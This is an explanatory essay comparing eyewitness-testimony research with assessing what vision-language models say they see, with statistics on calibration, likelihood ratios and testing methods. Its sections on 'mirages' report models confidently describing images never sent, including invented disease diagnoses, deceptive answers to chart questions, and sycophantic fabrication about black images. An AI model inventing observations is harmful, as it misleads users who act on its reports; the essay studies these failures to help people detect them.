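# Lessons from eyewitness research for judging what AI systems say they observed

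## What judging someone else's observation involves

Eyewitness research is the branch of psychology that studies how accurately people report what they saw and how well others can judge those reports. It grew up around criminal trials, where jurors have to decide what happened at an event they did not attend. Users of AI systems are now often in the same position when they upload a photograph or screen recording, ask a model what is in it, and act on the answer without looking at it closely, or at all. Both are fact-finders, people who must decide what happened from others' reports. They work from perceptual reports, which are statements of what a witness or a model saw or heard in a particular scene, image, recording or screen.

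The case of Uriah Courtney turned on two such reports. On 24 November 2004 a man attacked a 16-year-old girl in Lemon Grove, California. According to The Innocence Center's *Uriah Courtney*, a summary of the case, the police had no leads until someone reported a truck like the one the girl had described. It belonged to Courtney's stepfather. Detectives showed her six photographs, one of them Courtney's, and she answered: "Not sure, but the most similar is number 4." The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence written for American judges, puts her confidence in that choice at 60%. (The Innocence Center's wording could attach the 60% to the truck, but she had put the truck at about 80% and felt less sure of the man, so the figure fits the man better.)

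By the trial, the victim was sure that Courtney was her attacker. A passing driver who had seen the attacker also identified Courtney and expressed no doubt. Courtney's boss and a co-worker said he was at a demolition job at the time of the attack, and pay records supported their account, but the jury convicted him and the judge sentenced him to life in prison. In 2012 the court allowed new DNA tests on the victim's clothing. The DNA profile excluded Courtney and matched a convicted felon who lived near the scene. KPBS (2013), the San Diego public broadcaster, quoted a law school as saying that this man "bore a striking physical resemblance to Courtney". Courtney left prison in 2013, after eight years.

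Nobody in this story seems to have lied. The victim learned nothing more about the attacker's face between the lineup and the trial, yet her confidence rose from 60% to certainty. Confidence often rises this way once other people reinforce a witness's choice. Even the 60% should be discounted somewhat. Both witnesses had described a man with a goatee, but only two of the five other men in the photographs had any facial hair, and Courtney's goatee was the most conspicuous. The officer who ran the lineup also knew which man was the suspect.

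The case is one of many. DNA testing has exonerated more than 375 people convicted in the United States, and by the National Academies' count, about 70% of them were convicted partly on mistaken eyewitness identifications. That figure describes how wrongful convictions come about, but it isn't the error rate of eyewitnesses, because a list of exonerations leaves out the many correct identifications.

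### The witness as an instrument

The National Academies guide proposes that courts think of an eyewitness as a biological instrument that records, recovers and reports events. Anyone relying on an instrument needs to know how people will use it, how it works and how well it works. On this view, the fact-finder's task is to predict how often reports obtained under similar conditions turn out to be right, rather than to decide whether to believe a particular person. Weather forecasters and doctors giving a prognosis make similar predictions. A court almost never has the true answer to compare with the testimony, but researchers who stage a crime in a laboratory know who committed it. They can therefore measure how accuracy changes with distance, lighting, delay or the design of a lineup, and a court can look up the conditions that resemble its own case.

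The guide acknowledges a gap in this reasoning, because the accuracy rate for witnesses in general under certain conditions may differ from the probability that a particular witness is right. It discourages experts from estimating that probability for an individual witness, partly because the judgment belongs to the court and partly because too many unknown variables affect any single case. Users of AI systems face the same gap. A model that correctly answers 90% of the questions on a published test does not necessarily have a 90% chance of reading a particular creased receipt correctly. But the gap is easier to narrow for a model than for a person because the two arrive at their reports differently.

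### Four dangers of testimony

Lawyers had a list of the ways testimony fails well before psychologists ran experiments on it. *Triangulating Hearsay* (Tribe, 1974) presents the list as a triangle whose corners are the statement, the speaker's belief, and the event. The fact-finder has to infer the belief from the statement, and then the event from the belief. The first inference can fail because the listener misunderstands ambiguous words or because the speaker is insincere. The second can fail because the speaker misperceived the event or misremembers it.

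Official lists of what to consider when judging testimony vary a little. The committee notes to the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013) name perception, memory and narration, and treat sincerity as an aspect of those three. The Advisory Committee on Evidence's *Preliminary Note on Hearsay* restates them as questions a layman could ask. Did the witness perceive the event? Was the witness's present memory constructed after the event? Did the witness use words in their ordinary sense?

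That last question is easy to overlook, and it mattered in the Courtney case. Calling number 4 "most similar" only compares it with the other five photographs. The statement may well have been true, because the attacker looked like Courtney and number 4 could have been the closest of the six. But investigators treated it as an identification of the attacker.

The middle corner of the triangle, the speaker's belief, is hard to apply to a model because it is unclear what a model's belief would be, or whether the word applies. Tribe notes in a footnote that a strict behaviourist might ignore the speaker's mind and ask only how often the event accompanies the statement. Tribe doubted that this was a coherent way to think about people, but it is at least practical for a model, which can be shown many images with known contents to count how often the things it reports are there. Tribe added that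 even a behaviourist would want to know about the speaker's eyesight, use of language and tendency to lie, because these change the frequency. The same holds for models. For example, a count made on clear photographs of animals will mislead someone who is asking about dim security footage.

So the old dangers remain useful as a list of places where error can enter. A model may lose a detail when it converts the image into numbers, or it may describe correctly what it extracted in words that the user misreads. It may also produce the answer the user seems to want, which is the nearest thing to insincerity and requires no intention to deceive. (For machines in court, *Machine Testimony* (2017), an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, offers a counterpart list of "black box dangers".)

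### How a person arrives at a report

The National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014) describes an imagined witness who hears a muffled scream and then comes face to face with a man hurrying round the corner. Light from the scene falls on the retina. The witness attends to some features of the man's face, and most of the rest never reaches awareness. The brain assembles the selected features into a coherent impression and holds it in short-term memory, which has little room and is easily disturbed by other thoughts. Part of the impression passes into long-term memory. Later, at a lineup, the witness looks at a new set of faces, retrieves what remains of the remembered face and compares them. If the resemblance passes an internal threshold, which researchers call the decision criterion, the witness makes an identification.

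Errors can begin with perception, because the brain fills gaps in what the eye sees with what it expects to find. In a 1949 experiment described in the National Academies guide, Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some of them in the wrong colour, such as a red eight of spades. Viewers often reported seeing an ordinary card and firmly defended the mistake when questioned.

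Errors also arise while a memory is stored. In the nineteenth century, Hermann Ebbinghaus tested recall of nonsense syllables and found that two-thirds of the material was forgotten after 24 hours. A face seen in an emergency is too different from a nonsense syllable for the exact fraction to apply, but later work also finds that forgetting is fast at first and then slows. Memories can take in new information too. A witness who hears from the police that the suspect has a goatee may later remember seeing one, because people often remember information but forget where they got it. Retrieving a memory can also change it, so after a witness looks for a face in one lineup, a second lineup may test an altered memory.

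### How a vision-language model arrives at a report

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images, and often video, together with text as input and answers in text. The introductory textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides it into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two. The encoder commonly cuts the image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. After further processing, these lists become visual tokens. The language model receives an image as visual tokens, just as it receives text as tokens that are words or pieces of words.

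In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels. The encoder compares patches with one another before averaging them, so a token carries much more than the average colour of its square. But a distant number plate may fall within one or two tokens, and the language model cannot access any detail that the encoder did not preserve there. Other models use hundreds to thousands of tokens per image.

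The model places the visual tokens in its context, the full sequence of tokens it works from, next to the user's question and any earlier conversation. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on compressing visual tokens, sets out the rest. The model reads the whole sequence in a single pass and then generates the answer one token at a time. If V stands for the visual tokens, T for the text and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer, the probability of an answer is

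p(answer | V, T) = p(y₁ | V, T) × p(y₂ | V, T, y₁) × p(y₃ | V, T, y₁, y₂) × …

Each new token depends on the image, the text and everything the model has written so far. If the answer begins by calling a grey van white, the word "white" becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Vo explains that the model may choose each token at random, weighted by probability, instead of always taking the most likely one. The same image and question can therefore produce different answers on different runs.

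### Where the two sequences differ

A witness at a lineup relies on what they still remember of a glimpse, while a model that still has the visual tokens in its context has all of them, unchanged, whether the user asks after a second or a week. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) notes that every word of the answer can in principle draw on the original image tokens, then examines whether models actually use them this way.

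There are reasons to doubt that they do so consistently. A model draws on earlier tokens through attention, a set of weights that add up to one. *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) points out that the number of image tokens stays fixed while the text grows, so the image's share of attention must shrink unless the model concentrates more and more on the image. If attention were perfectly even, which it never is, 256 image tokens would receive 84% of the weight alongside a 50-token question, and 11% after the model had written 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

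*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) tracked attention to the image during long reasoning and found that it fell markedly, eventually to negligible levels. The paper calls this visual forgetting. Reinserting the image at regular intervals raised performance about 1.5% above that of ordinary reasoning. The gain is real but seems small if visual forgetting is, as the paper says, the fundamental cause holding such reasoning back.

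Attention is also an imperfect measure. *Remember-R1* (2026) measures forgetting as the image's share of attention early in an answer minus its share late in the answer, but acknowledges that this share does not fully describe what the model is doing. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* found that, at every stage of the answer, visual tokens had most of their influence in the model's intermediate layers and much less in the final ones. A fact-finder can safely conclude that a model can usually consult the image again, but should not assume that it did.

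A user can also start over by opening a new conversation with the same model, uploading the file again and asking a better question. The new conversation contains nothing from the earlier questioning. A detective who has mentioned a goatee to a witness, by contrast, can't restore the witness's memory to what it was before. Some products carry notes about the user from one conversation to the next, and the user has to switch that feature off to start fresh.

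The third difference affects how well general rates apply to individual reports. Researchers can test one model on thousands of images with known contents, using the same wording and settings as the user, and can show it the disputed image a hundred times. With human witnesses, they have to pool results from many people who each saw something once. Researchers can therefore estimate the behaviourist's frequency for a model, which they could never do for the girl in Lemon Grove. They still have to judge whether the test images resemble the disputed one closely enough, because testing can't settle that.

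All three advantages assume that the image, or at least the original file, is still available. This is often not the case with AI agents, which carry out long tasks by operating software. An agent might view forty screens, write a short summary of each, discard the screenshots to save space and report an hour later from the summaries. It is then much closer to a witness relying on memory. If the summary omitted the delivery date, later questions cannot recover it, and if it recorded the date wrongly, every later answer will repeat the same error. A summary can also mix what was on the screen with what the user had said beforehand, much as the witness in the earlier example blended the detective's goatee with the face. Before weighing an agent's report, it helps to find out whether the model produced it from the image or from notes, and whether anyone kept the image.

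### Measuring what a report is worth

In 1978 the psychologist Gary Wells divided the influences on eyewitness accuracy into two classes, which the field has used ever since. Estimator variables are conditions of the observation that investigators cannot change, such as distance or lighting. System variables are features of how the report is obtained that investigators control, such as the wording of a question. In Courtney's case, the driver's brief view was an estimator variable, and the shortage of men with goatees in the lineup was a system variable. For a model, blur in the only surviving copy of a photograph is an estimator variable, and the wording of the prompt is a system variable. But if the user uploaded a compressed copy and still has the original, image quality is a system variable too, because the user can control it.

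Stated confidence needs two measures. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of reports that are correct at that confidence: of all the reports made at 80%, do about 80% turn out right? Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct reports from wrong ones. The two can come apart completely. A model that attaches 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration and no discrimination, so its confidence gives no help in deciding which answers to check. One that attaches 99% to its correct answers and 95% to its wrong ones is badly calibrated but separates them perfectly, and a user who knew this could rely on the first group and discard the second. (The National Academies guide also uses "discrimination" for a witness's ability to tell the culprit from an innocent suspect, which is a different quantity.)

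Wixted and Wells (2017) concluded that at a first, properly run identification, eyewitnesses with low confidence are often wrong and those with high confidence are surprisingly accurate. By that standard, the useful evidence in Courtney's case was the hesitation at the lineup, and the certainty in the courtroom added nothing.

A jury, the National Academies guide observes, has to ask whether the testimony is more likely under one account of events or under another. The likelihood ratio puts a number on the comparison. It is how much more probable a report is if the thing reported is there than if it is not. Suppose a model checks photographs of corridors for fire extinguishers:

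- It answers "yes" for 90 of every 100 photographs that contain an extinguisher and for 10 of every 100 that do not.
- The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9.

A "yes" multiplies the odds that an extinguisher is present by nine. How much the fact-finder should trust that "yes" also depends on the base rate, which is how often the thing reported occurs in the cases examined. If half of the corridors have an extinguisher, the odds start at 1 to 1 and a "yes" is right 90% of the time. If only one corridor in a hundred has one, the same model, with the same error rates, answers "yes" correctly 9 times and wrongly 99 times in 1,000 photographs, so a "yes" is right about 8% of the time.

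The likelihood ratio also depends on the decision criterion. The National Research Council illustrates the criterion with a phone on vibrate. People who dread missing a call feel phantom buzzes, while those who care less miss real ones, even if both groups have equally sensitive skin. Suppose a stricter instruction makes the same model answer "yes" for only 60 of the 100 photographs with an extinguisher and 1 of the 100 without. On the usual statistical model of detection, its ability to tell the two kinds apart is practically unchanged, but the likelihood ratio of a "yes" rises from 9 to 60. A "no" becomes less informative, dividing the odds by about two and a half instead of nine. Eyewitness researchers had the same problem when they first judged lineup designs by a ratio of correct to mistaken identifications. On that measure, showing photographs one at a time seemed better than showing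 them together. Later analyses separated ability from caution and found a small advantage for showing them together.

The likelihood ratio also helps explain what went wrong for Courtney. A witness who picks the photograph most like the attacker will pick Courtney if he is guilty, and very probably also if the attacker is another man who looks strikingly like him. The likelihood ratio of her choice between those two possibilities was therefore close to one, however confident she later became.

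### When an eyewitness finding carries over

Findings from eyewitness research can reasonably be applied to an AI model's reports if the cause of the finding also exists in the model, or if that cause is absent or unknown but someone has measured the same effect in the model. A resemblance between a witness and a model is not enough. How much a finding is worth depends on which of the two conditions it meets.

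Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve does not apply to an image left in a conversation overnight, because image tokens do not decay. The trick-card finding is more likely to apply. The language model inside a vision-language model has learned from a great deal of text what usually goes with what, and those expectations could override a red spade. That is a reason to look for the effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Researchers can measure its size only for particular models and conditions, and developers replace models so quickly that a result from 2025 may not apply to any model still in use.

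An effect seen in human witnesses can also appear in AI systems for a different reason, and then the usual remedy may not work. Visual forgetting in a model looks like human forgetting. Investigators can limit the effect in a witness by testing their memory early, before they forget more. Testing early doesn't help when a model still has the whole image in its context but has stopped using it. In that case, the user should supply the image again.

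## Checking that the model had something to observe

Before a court considers how well a witness saw something, it asks whether the witness saw it at all. Rule 602 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a witness testify to a matter only if there is enough evidence to find that the witness has personal knowledge of it. Someone who was in another town during a robbery can't testify about the robber's coat, however good the description. The requirement is usually easy to meet, because the witness's own testimony can be enough, such as "I was standing at the till."

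The first check is whether the model received the image, because questions about lighting, wording or confidence only make sense if there was an observation. The model's claim to have seen an image is not enough to establish this. An upload can fail, a user can forget to attach the file, and a program that passes work between several AI systems can lose an image on the way. The model may describe the picture anyway, often after an opening such as "Based on the image provided". Researchers call such a confident description of a missing image a mirage.

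### Answers about pictures nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) measured how often this happens. The group, based mainly at Stanford University, wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to models without any pictures. The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates, floor plans and paintings. GPT-5 then checked whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate, the share of answers that did neither, averaged above 60% for the models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025.

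The answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of exactly ninety-eight people. Asked what tissue was on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Comparing the two answers reveals that they were invented, but someone who asks only one model can't make that comparison.

The wording around the question made a large difference. Researchers who test vision-language models often begin with an instruction such as "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." With that instruction and no picture, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues used developers' programming interfaces for their tests, and noticed that the ordinary chat products reported a missing image more often. This advantage disappeared when a prompt included the words "Number of attachments: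 1". File-handling software may well add a line like that automatically, even when the file is missing.

Rates also change between model versions, and they don't always fall. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, describes training the model on tasks with images or other essential material removed, and rewarding it for admitting that it could not do them. OpenAI then tested it on questions about charts, with the charts removed. The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3, an earlier model.

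Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported rates of 34.3% for GPT-5.1 and 88.8% for GPT-5.2 on chart questions with strict output requirements. Some of those prompts allowed only an integer as the answer, so the model couldn't say that the chart was missing without breaking the instructions. With looser requirements, the rate for GPT-5.2 fell to 54%, still well above the 34.1% for GPT-5.1. A user who wants a one-word answer should therefore allow "no image" as an answer, though that won't remove the problem.

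Later work suggests that mirages remained common in 2026. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found rates between 57.3% and 75.0% in 14 vision-language models, using 19,004 samples from ten subject areas. None of these tests covers the flagship models released since the summer of 2026, so anyone using one of those would need to run the check themselves.

### High scores without images

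Missing files are fairly rare. The more common worry is that a model has the image but answers mostly from the question. Asadi and colleagues looked for signs of this in six image and video benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro with and without the visual material. Without it, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average.

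Luck explains part of this, but not most of it. One of the six consists of yes/no questions about radiology images, and random guessing would get about half of those right. But on 1,042 five-option microscopy questions, where random guessing would get about 20% right, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% correctly with the images and 43.8% without them.

Results also vary considerably around the average. By the paper's counts, Gemini 3 Pro answered 68.8% of the microscopy questions correctly with images and 32% without, so it kept less than half of its accuracy. This seems to conflict with the paper's claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added.

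The researchers also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On questions it had not seen before, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions must have contained many clues to the answers, since the model had no other information about the X-rays.

As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the models being compared can answer without the image. Doing this for three models removed about three-quarters of each of three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining microscopy questions. That score probably understates the model's ability, because the procedure also deletes lucky guesses and many easy questions. The score is below chance, which suggests that the remaining questions were unusually hard. Asadi and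 colleagues acknowledge that the cleaned scores are only useful for comparing those models with one another. Still, a user who chose a model for its high score on a medical benchmark may know very little about how well it reads scans.

The observations a model invents can also be skewed towards disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching one. "Normal" was among the most frequent answers, but more answers named a disease, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment, so the experiment is better evidence of what the model invents than of how often it would invent something without that false statement. Even so, a patient whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could receive a diagnosis of cancer.

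A check that tells the model the image is missing will underestimate how much of the model's usual answer comes from the question alone. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 three of the benchmarks without images again, but this time they told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three. On the broadest benchmark, the model had done better in 23 subject categories when nobody mentioned the missing image, worse in five and equally well in two. The paper suggests that an explicit request to guess makes the model more cautious, so it makes less use of subtle patterns in the question, but the paper doesn't establish the mechanism.

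### Why training allows it

Training adjusts a model so that it gives higher probability to the correct answers in its examples. The penalty for falling short, known as the loss, is usually the average of −log p(correct answer). Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work out how much of this penalty falls on a model that ignores the image altogether:

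lowest loss without using the image − lowest loss using it = I(answer; image | question)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image tells us about the answer once we know the question. Suppose a collection of X-rays comes with the question "Is there a fracture?", the image always shows the answer, and the answer is "no" in 95 cases out of 100. A model that has learned these odds but never uses the image incurs a penalty of only 0.29 bits per question. If half of the answers were "no", the penalty would be a full bit. When the answers are easy to guess from the questions alone, using the image can reduce the training loss only slightly.

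In practice, the size of the penalty depends on the subject. Across the study's ten subject areas, having the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. The formula also compares the best possible models of each kind, so it shows that standard training allows models to ignore the image, but not that it produces models that do.

Ahmed and colleagues add a second argument that applies more directly to missing files. If every training example comes with the right picture, the loss never depends on what the model does without one, so training neither corrects made-up answers nor rewards the model for declining to answer. They suppose that the model then answers as though it had been shown the kind of image that usually comes with such a question. Medical images tend to enter collections because something is wrong with the patient, which would account for the excess of disease in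 the invented diagnoses. This explanation is plausible, but the mechanism has not been measured.

The obvious remedy is to include bad inputs in the training data. Ahmed and colleagues paired each training question with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same subject area and a wrong image from a different one, and trained the model to decline in the last three cases. They tried this on ten models, some more than once with different random starting points. The models gave mirage answers to between 45.0% and 88.2% of the bad inputs before the training, and to between 2.9% and 18.1% afterwards.

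The improvement was uneven. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from Alibaba, mirages on black images fell from 73.9% to 0.4%, but mirages on wrong images from the same subject fell only from 37.5% to 24.4%. The model's refusal rate on good images also rose from 2.6% to 14.8%, and in one training run of another model it reached 44.3%. A fact-finder relying on a model trained this way would get fewer invented observations but more refusals to answer when the image was good.

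Other researchers try to catch mirages as they occur. Miah and colleagues' method uses a separate image-matching model to check whether the picture is relevant to the question, and withholds the answer if it isn't. This cut the mirage rate to 7.5%. The method can stop an answer about a chest X-ray when the file is a holiday photo, but it may not stop a model from describing a red car that isn't in a street photograph, because the photograph is still relevant to the question.

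In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of two open models to recognise mirage-like answers given while the image was present. On radiology questions, the basic probes were right 72% to 75% of the time, and probes that compared the activations with and without the image reached 96% or more. These numbers need some caution because the researchers labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the picture. A model that examined a photograph of a swan and called it white would get that label if it also guessed "white" without the photograph. The researchers hypothesise that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model forms something like a false image internally and one in which it answers from the text alone.

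### Black images and a corrected result

A black image is a convenient substitute for a missing one, but researchers can easily misread models' answers to it, as one much-revised paper shows. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) gave nine models 1,000 questions each and replaced the pictures with black rectangles. In early versions of the paper, they concluded that the models mostly fabricated answers. They classified 75.9% of the 9,000 cases as visual sycophancy, meaning that the model invented an answer even though the black image had changed its internal probabilities as it should. They found no clear refusals.

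The mistake came from an indirect test, which compared the probability that a model gave to its own answer with the probability it gave to a ready-made refusal, such as "The image is completely black." If the model's own answer was more probable, it was counted as a fabrication. But a model's own answer is nearly always more probable than a sentence somebody else wrote, even when that answer is itself a refusal. The test counted a fabrication in 6,827 of the 6,828 cases to which it applied. It ranked Qwen3-VL-32B among the models that fabricated most, although that model had invented an answer for only 1.1% of the black images.

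The corrected version classifies what the models actually wrote. It puts 28.1% of cases under visual sycophancy and 47.8% under explicit refusal, and withdraws the claim that fabrication dominates. The 28.1% is not the overall rate of invention, because the paper puts some fabricated answers in other categories. Across the nine models, an average of about 47% of replies to black images were invented, but hardly any model was close to that average. Qwen3-VL-32B almost always refused, while Molmo2-4B invented an answer 99.4% of the time.

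Looking for signs of doubt in an answer won't reliably separate the two. In the paper's small human study, 20 of 25 replies in the visual sycophancy category contained no hint that anything was wrong with the picture. Detail can't settle the question either, even if it persuades readers.

### Mock witnesses

Eyewitness researchers faced a similar problem with lineups. When a witness picks out the suspect, the witness may remember the person, or the lineup may have made the choice obvious. In 1973 the psychologists Anthony Doob and Hershi Kirshenbaum described a way to tell which. Researchers recruit people who never saw the crime, read them the witness's description of the culprit and ask them to find the suspect in the lineup. If these mock witnesses choose the suspect more often than they would by chance, the lineup is biased.

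In a fair lineup of six, about one mock witness in six should choose the suspect. In Uriah Courtney's lineup, only three of the six men had any facial hair. Mock witnesses who knew to look for a goatee and chose at random among those three would have picked Courtney a third of the time, twice the chance rate.

Asking a model about a picture it hasn't been given works in much the same way. Any details in its answer, correct or not, come from the question and from what the model learned in training. The same model can serve as both the witness and the mock witness, which a person who has seen the crime cannot do.

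The comparison has limits. A lineup of six has a known chance rate, but a question like "What is parked outside the house?" has no obvious one. Mock witnesses also know that they never saw the crime, whereas the user should not tell the model that the image is missing, because GPT-5.1's results show that a model that is told this can answer quite differently.

### Running the comparison

Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the image. If they barely change, the answers don't depend on it. A fuller version asks exactly the same question under four conditions:

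- with the image itself
- with no image
- with a blank image of the same size
- with an unrelated image, or better, a different one each time

Because answers vary between runs, the user needs to ask the question many times under each condition, each time in a new conversation, and count how often the disputed detail appears. A quicker test checks only whether the file arrived. The user writes a random four-digit number in the corner of a copy and asks the model to read it. Without the image, the model has a one in 10,000 chance of getting the number right. A correct reading doesn't show that the model used the rest of the picture.

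Suppose the disputed detail is a red car, and the model reports a red car in 90% of runs on photographs known to contain one. If it also reports a red car in 60% of runs on photographs without one, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5. If it does so in only 5% of those runs, the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. Starting from even odds, which real cases seldom offer, the same report would raise the probability of a red car from 50% to 60% with the first ratio and to about 95% with the second.

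The 90% has to come from photographs whose contents someone has checked. Showing the model the disputed photograph a hundred times measures how consistent its answer is, but the model could make the same mistake every time. A small number of runs also leaves the rate of false reports uncertain. One false report in 20 runs is a rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 24%, and at 24% the likelihood ratio is below four. Ten false reports in 200 runs narrow the range to roughly 3% to 9%.

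Runs with no image are the easiest to do, but their false-report rate may not show how often a model would report a red car in a photograph of a street without one. A missing image gives the model a reason to say that it can't see anything, while the photograph gives it other things to see and perhaps misread. Hong and Quan's results show how much the answers can differ. For the black and noise images, the table gives the percentage of cases in which each model invented content. For the unrelated photographs, it gives the percentage in which the model claimed to see things from the question that were not there.

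| Model | Black image | Random noise | Unrelated photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1 | 0.3 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7 | 2.6 | 12.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2 | 17.6 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8 | 67.9 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 45.8 | 57.8 | 37.8 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.6 | 57.5 | 32.1 |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0 | 52.3 | 54.2 |
| Molmo2-4B | 99.4 | 79.1 | 37.1 |

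Testing with a black image can make a model look better or worse than it is. Qwen3-VL-32B did almost perfectly on the black image, yet claimed to see absent things in about one unrelated photograph in seven. Molmo2-4B did very badly on the black image but made such claims much less often about real photographs. Similarly, when Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline only black images, it declined all of them but still gave mirage answers to 91.6% of the wrong photographs.

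A model that reports a red car when given no image has failed a warning test, and its report deserves little weight until someone has tried it on photographs without red cars. A model that passes still needs that trial. The most informative photographs resemble the disputed one and lack only the detail in question, such as a similar street in similar light with a blue car or a red van. Someone has to check the photographs first, because a picture chosen as unrelated may happen to contain a red car. Ahmed and colleagues found only two likely cases of this among 3,000 pairs of questions and wrong images from the same subject area. Even so, when two people judged the models' answers to 140 such images, they disagreed about 46.

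## Estimating how often the model errs under the conditions of the observation

A model that has received the image can still misread it, and how often it does depends partly on the image. Eyewitness researchers have measured the same effect in people.

### What distance, light and fear do to witnesses

Some of the clearest measurements are of the effect of distance. The National Academies guide cites a study by Lockamyeir and colleagues for the claim that accuracy falls by about half between 3 and 20 metres. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) reanalyses an experiment by the same group, in which 3,762 people saw a target at a simulated distance and then tried to pick the face from a lineup. It uses a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), the difference between the average strength of the memory signal from the culprit's face and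 that from an innocent stranger's, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the witness can't tell the two apart. In the experiment, d′ was 1.58 at 3 metres and 0.29 at 20 metres. On the standard statistical model, a witness choosing between the culprit and one innocent person would be right about 87% of the time at 3 metres and 58% at 20 metres, compared with 50% by guessing.

In *Simulated viewing distance impairs the confidence–accuracy relationship*, Davis and Peterson (2022) imitated distance by blurring photographs, which is also a common way to test models. Students saw each face for 1.5 seconds and later had to pick out those faces from a larger set. One group recognised 77% of the clear faces but 52% of those blurred to look about 43 feet (13 metres) away. A second group recognised 79% of the clear faces but 40% of those blurred to look about 172 feet (52 metres) away. The second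 group also claimed to recognise 22% or 23% of the faces they had never seen, so the likelihood ratio of "I saw that face" fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

The guide repeats one study's rule of thumb that witnesses perform acceptably only in light above 15 lux, roughly twilight, and within 15 metres. Longer views also help, but courts often have only the witness's own estimate of the length, which is rarely accurate.

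Stress is harder to study because no ethics board would let researchers frighten people as badly as an assault does. The guide cites a meta-analysis that found that stress impaired identification. But experts disagree about how stress affects a memory while it is forming. The commentary *Correcting myths about stress and memory* describes a survey of 73 experts in which 78% of the general memory researchers agreed that stress during an event improves memory for it, compared with 32% of the eyewitness researchers.

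People also recognise faces of their own race better than faces of other races. Recent meta-analyses find this effect reliable but small, according to *The Effects of Handedness Consistency*, a study of face recognition. In one experiment with Asian and European participants, *On the Other Side of the Fence*, sensitivity (d′) was 0.68 for own-race faces and 0.52 for other-race faces. Even so, mistaken cross-race identifications contributed to the convictions of about half of the people later exonerated by DNA testing. *Two Factors in Face Recognition* (Zhou, Burton and Jenkins, 2021) found that already knowing a face mattered several times more than sharing its race.

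### From the average witness to one witness

All of these figures describe groups, and people differ a great deal. In one experiment described in the National Academies guide, 25 people tried to recognise faces at three levels of difficulty. Nearly everyone did almost perfectly on the easy faces. On the difficult ones, some still did almost perfectly while others got about 65% right, so an average would describe hardly anyone in the group.

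The guide suggests testing witnesses' ability to recognise faces, much as a court might ask for an eye test. Chad Dodson and colleagues found that even confident identifications are far more likely to be wrong when the witness scores poorly on such a test. A witness's score would therefore help in applying error rates measured across a group to that individual. It still wouldn't give the witness's error rate on the night of the crime, because nobody can repeat the same conditions, including the witness's fear, with many different attackers.

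### An error rate for one observer

A user can run almost that experiment on a model. Suppose an insurer asks a model whether a car in a dim photograph of a car park had a dented door. The insurer can collect other photographs taken by the same camera at the same time of evening, have someone establish which cars had dented doors, give the photographs to the same version of the model, and count its correct and false reports, as with the red car. If photographs from that camera are scarce, the insurer can darken or blur clear ones until they match the original.

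A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a model rarely errs. If a model makes no errors in n trials, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. A model that makes no false reports on 150 undamaged cars could therefore still have a false-report rate of about 2%.

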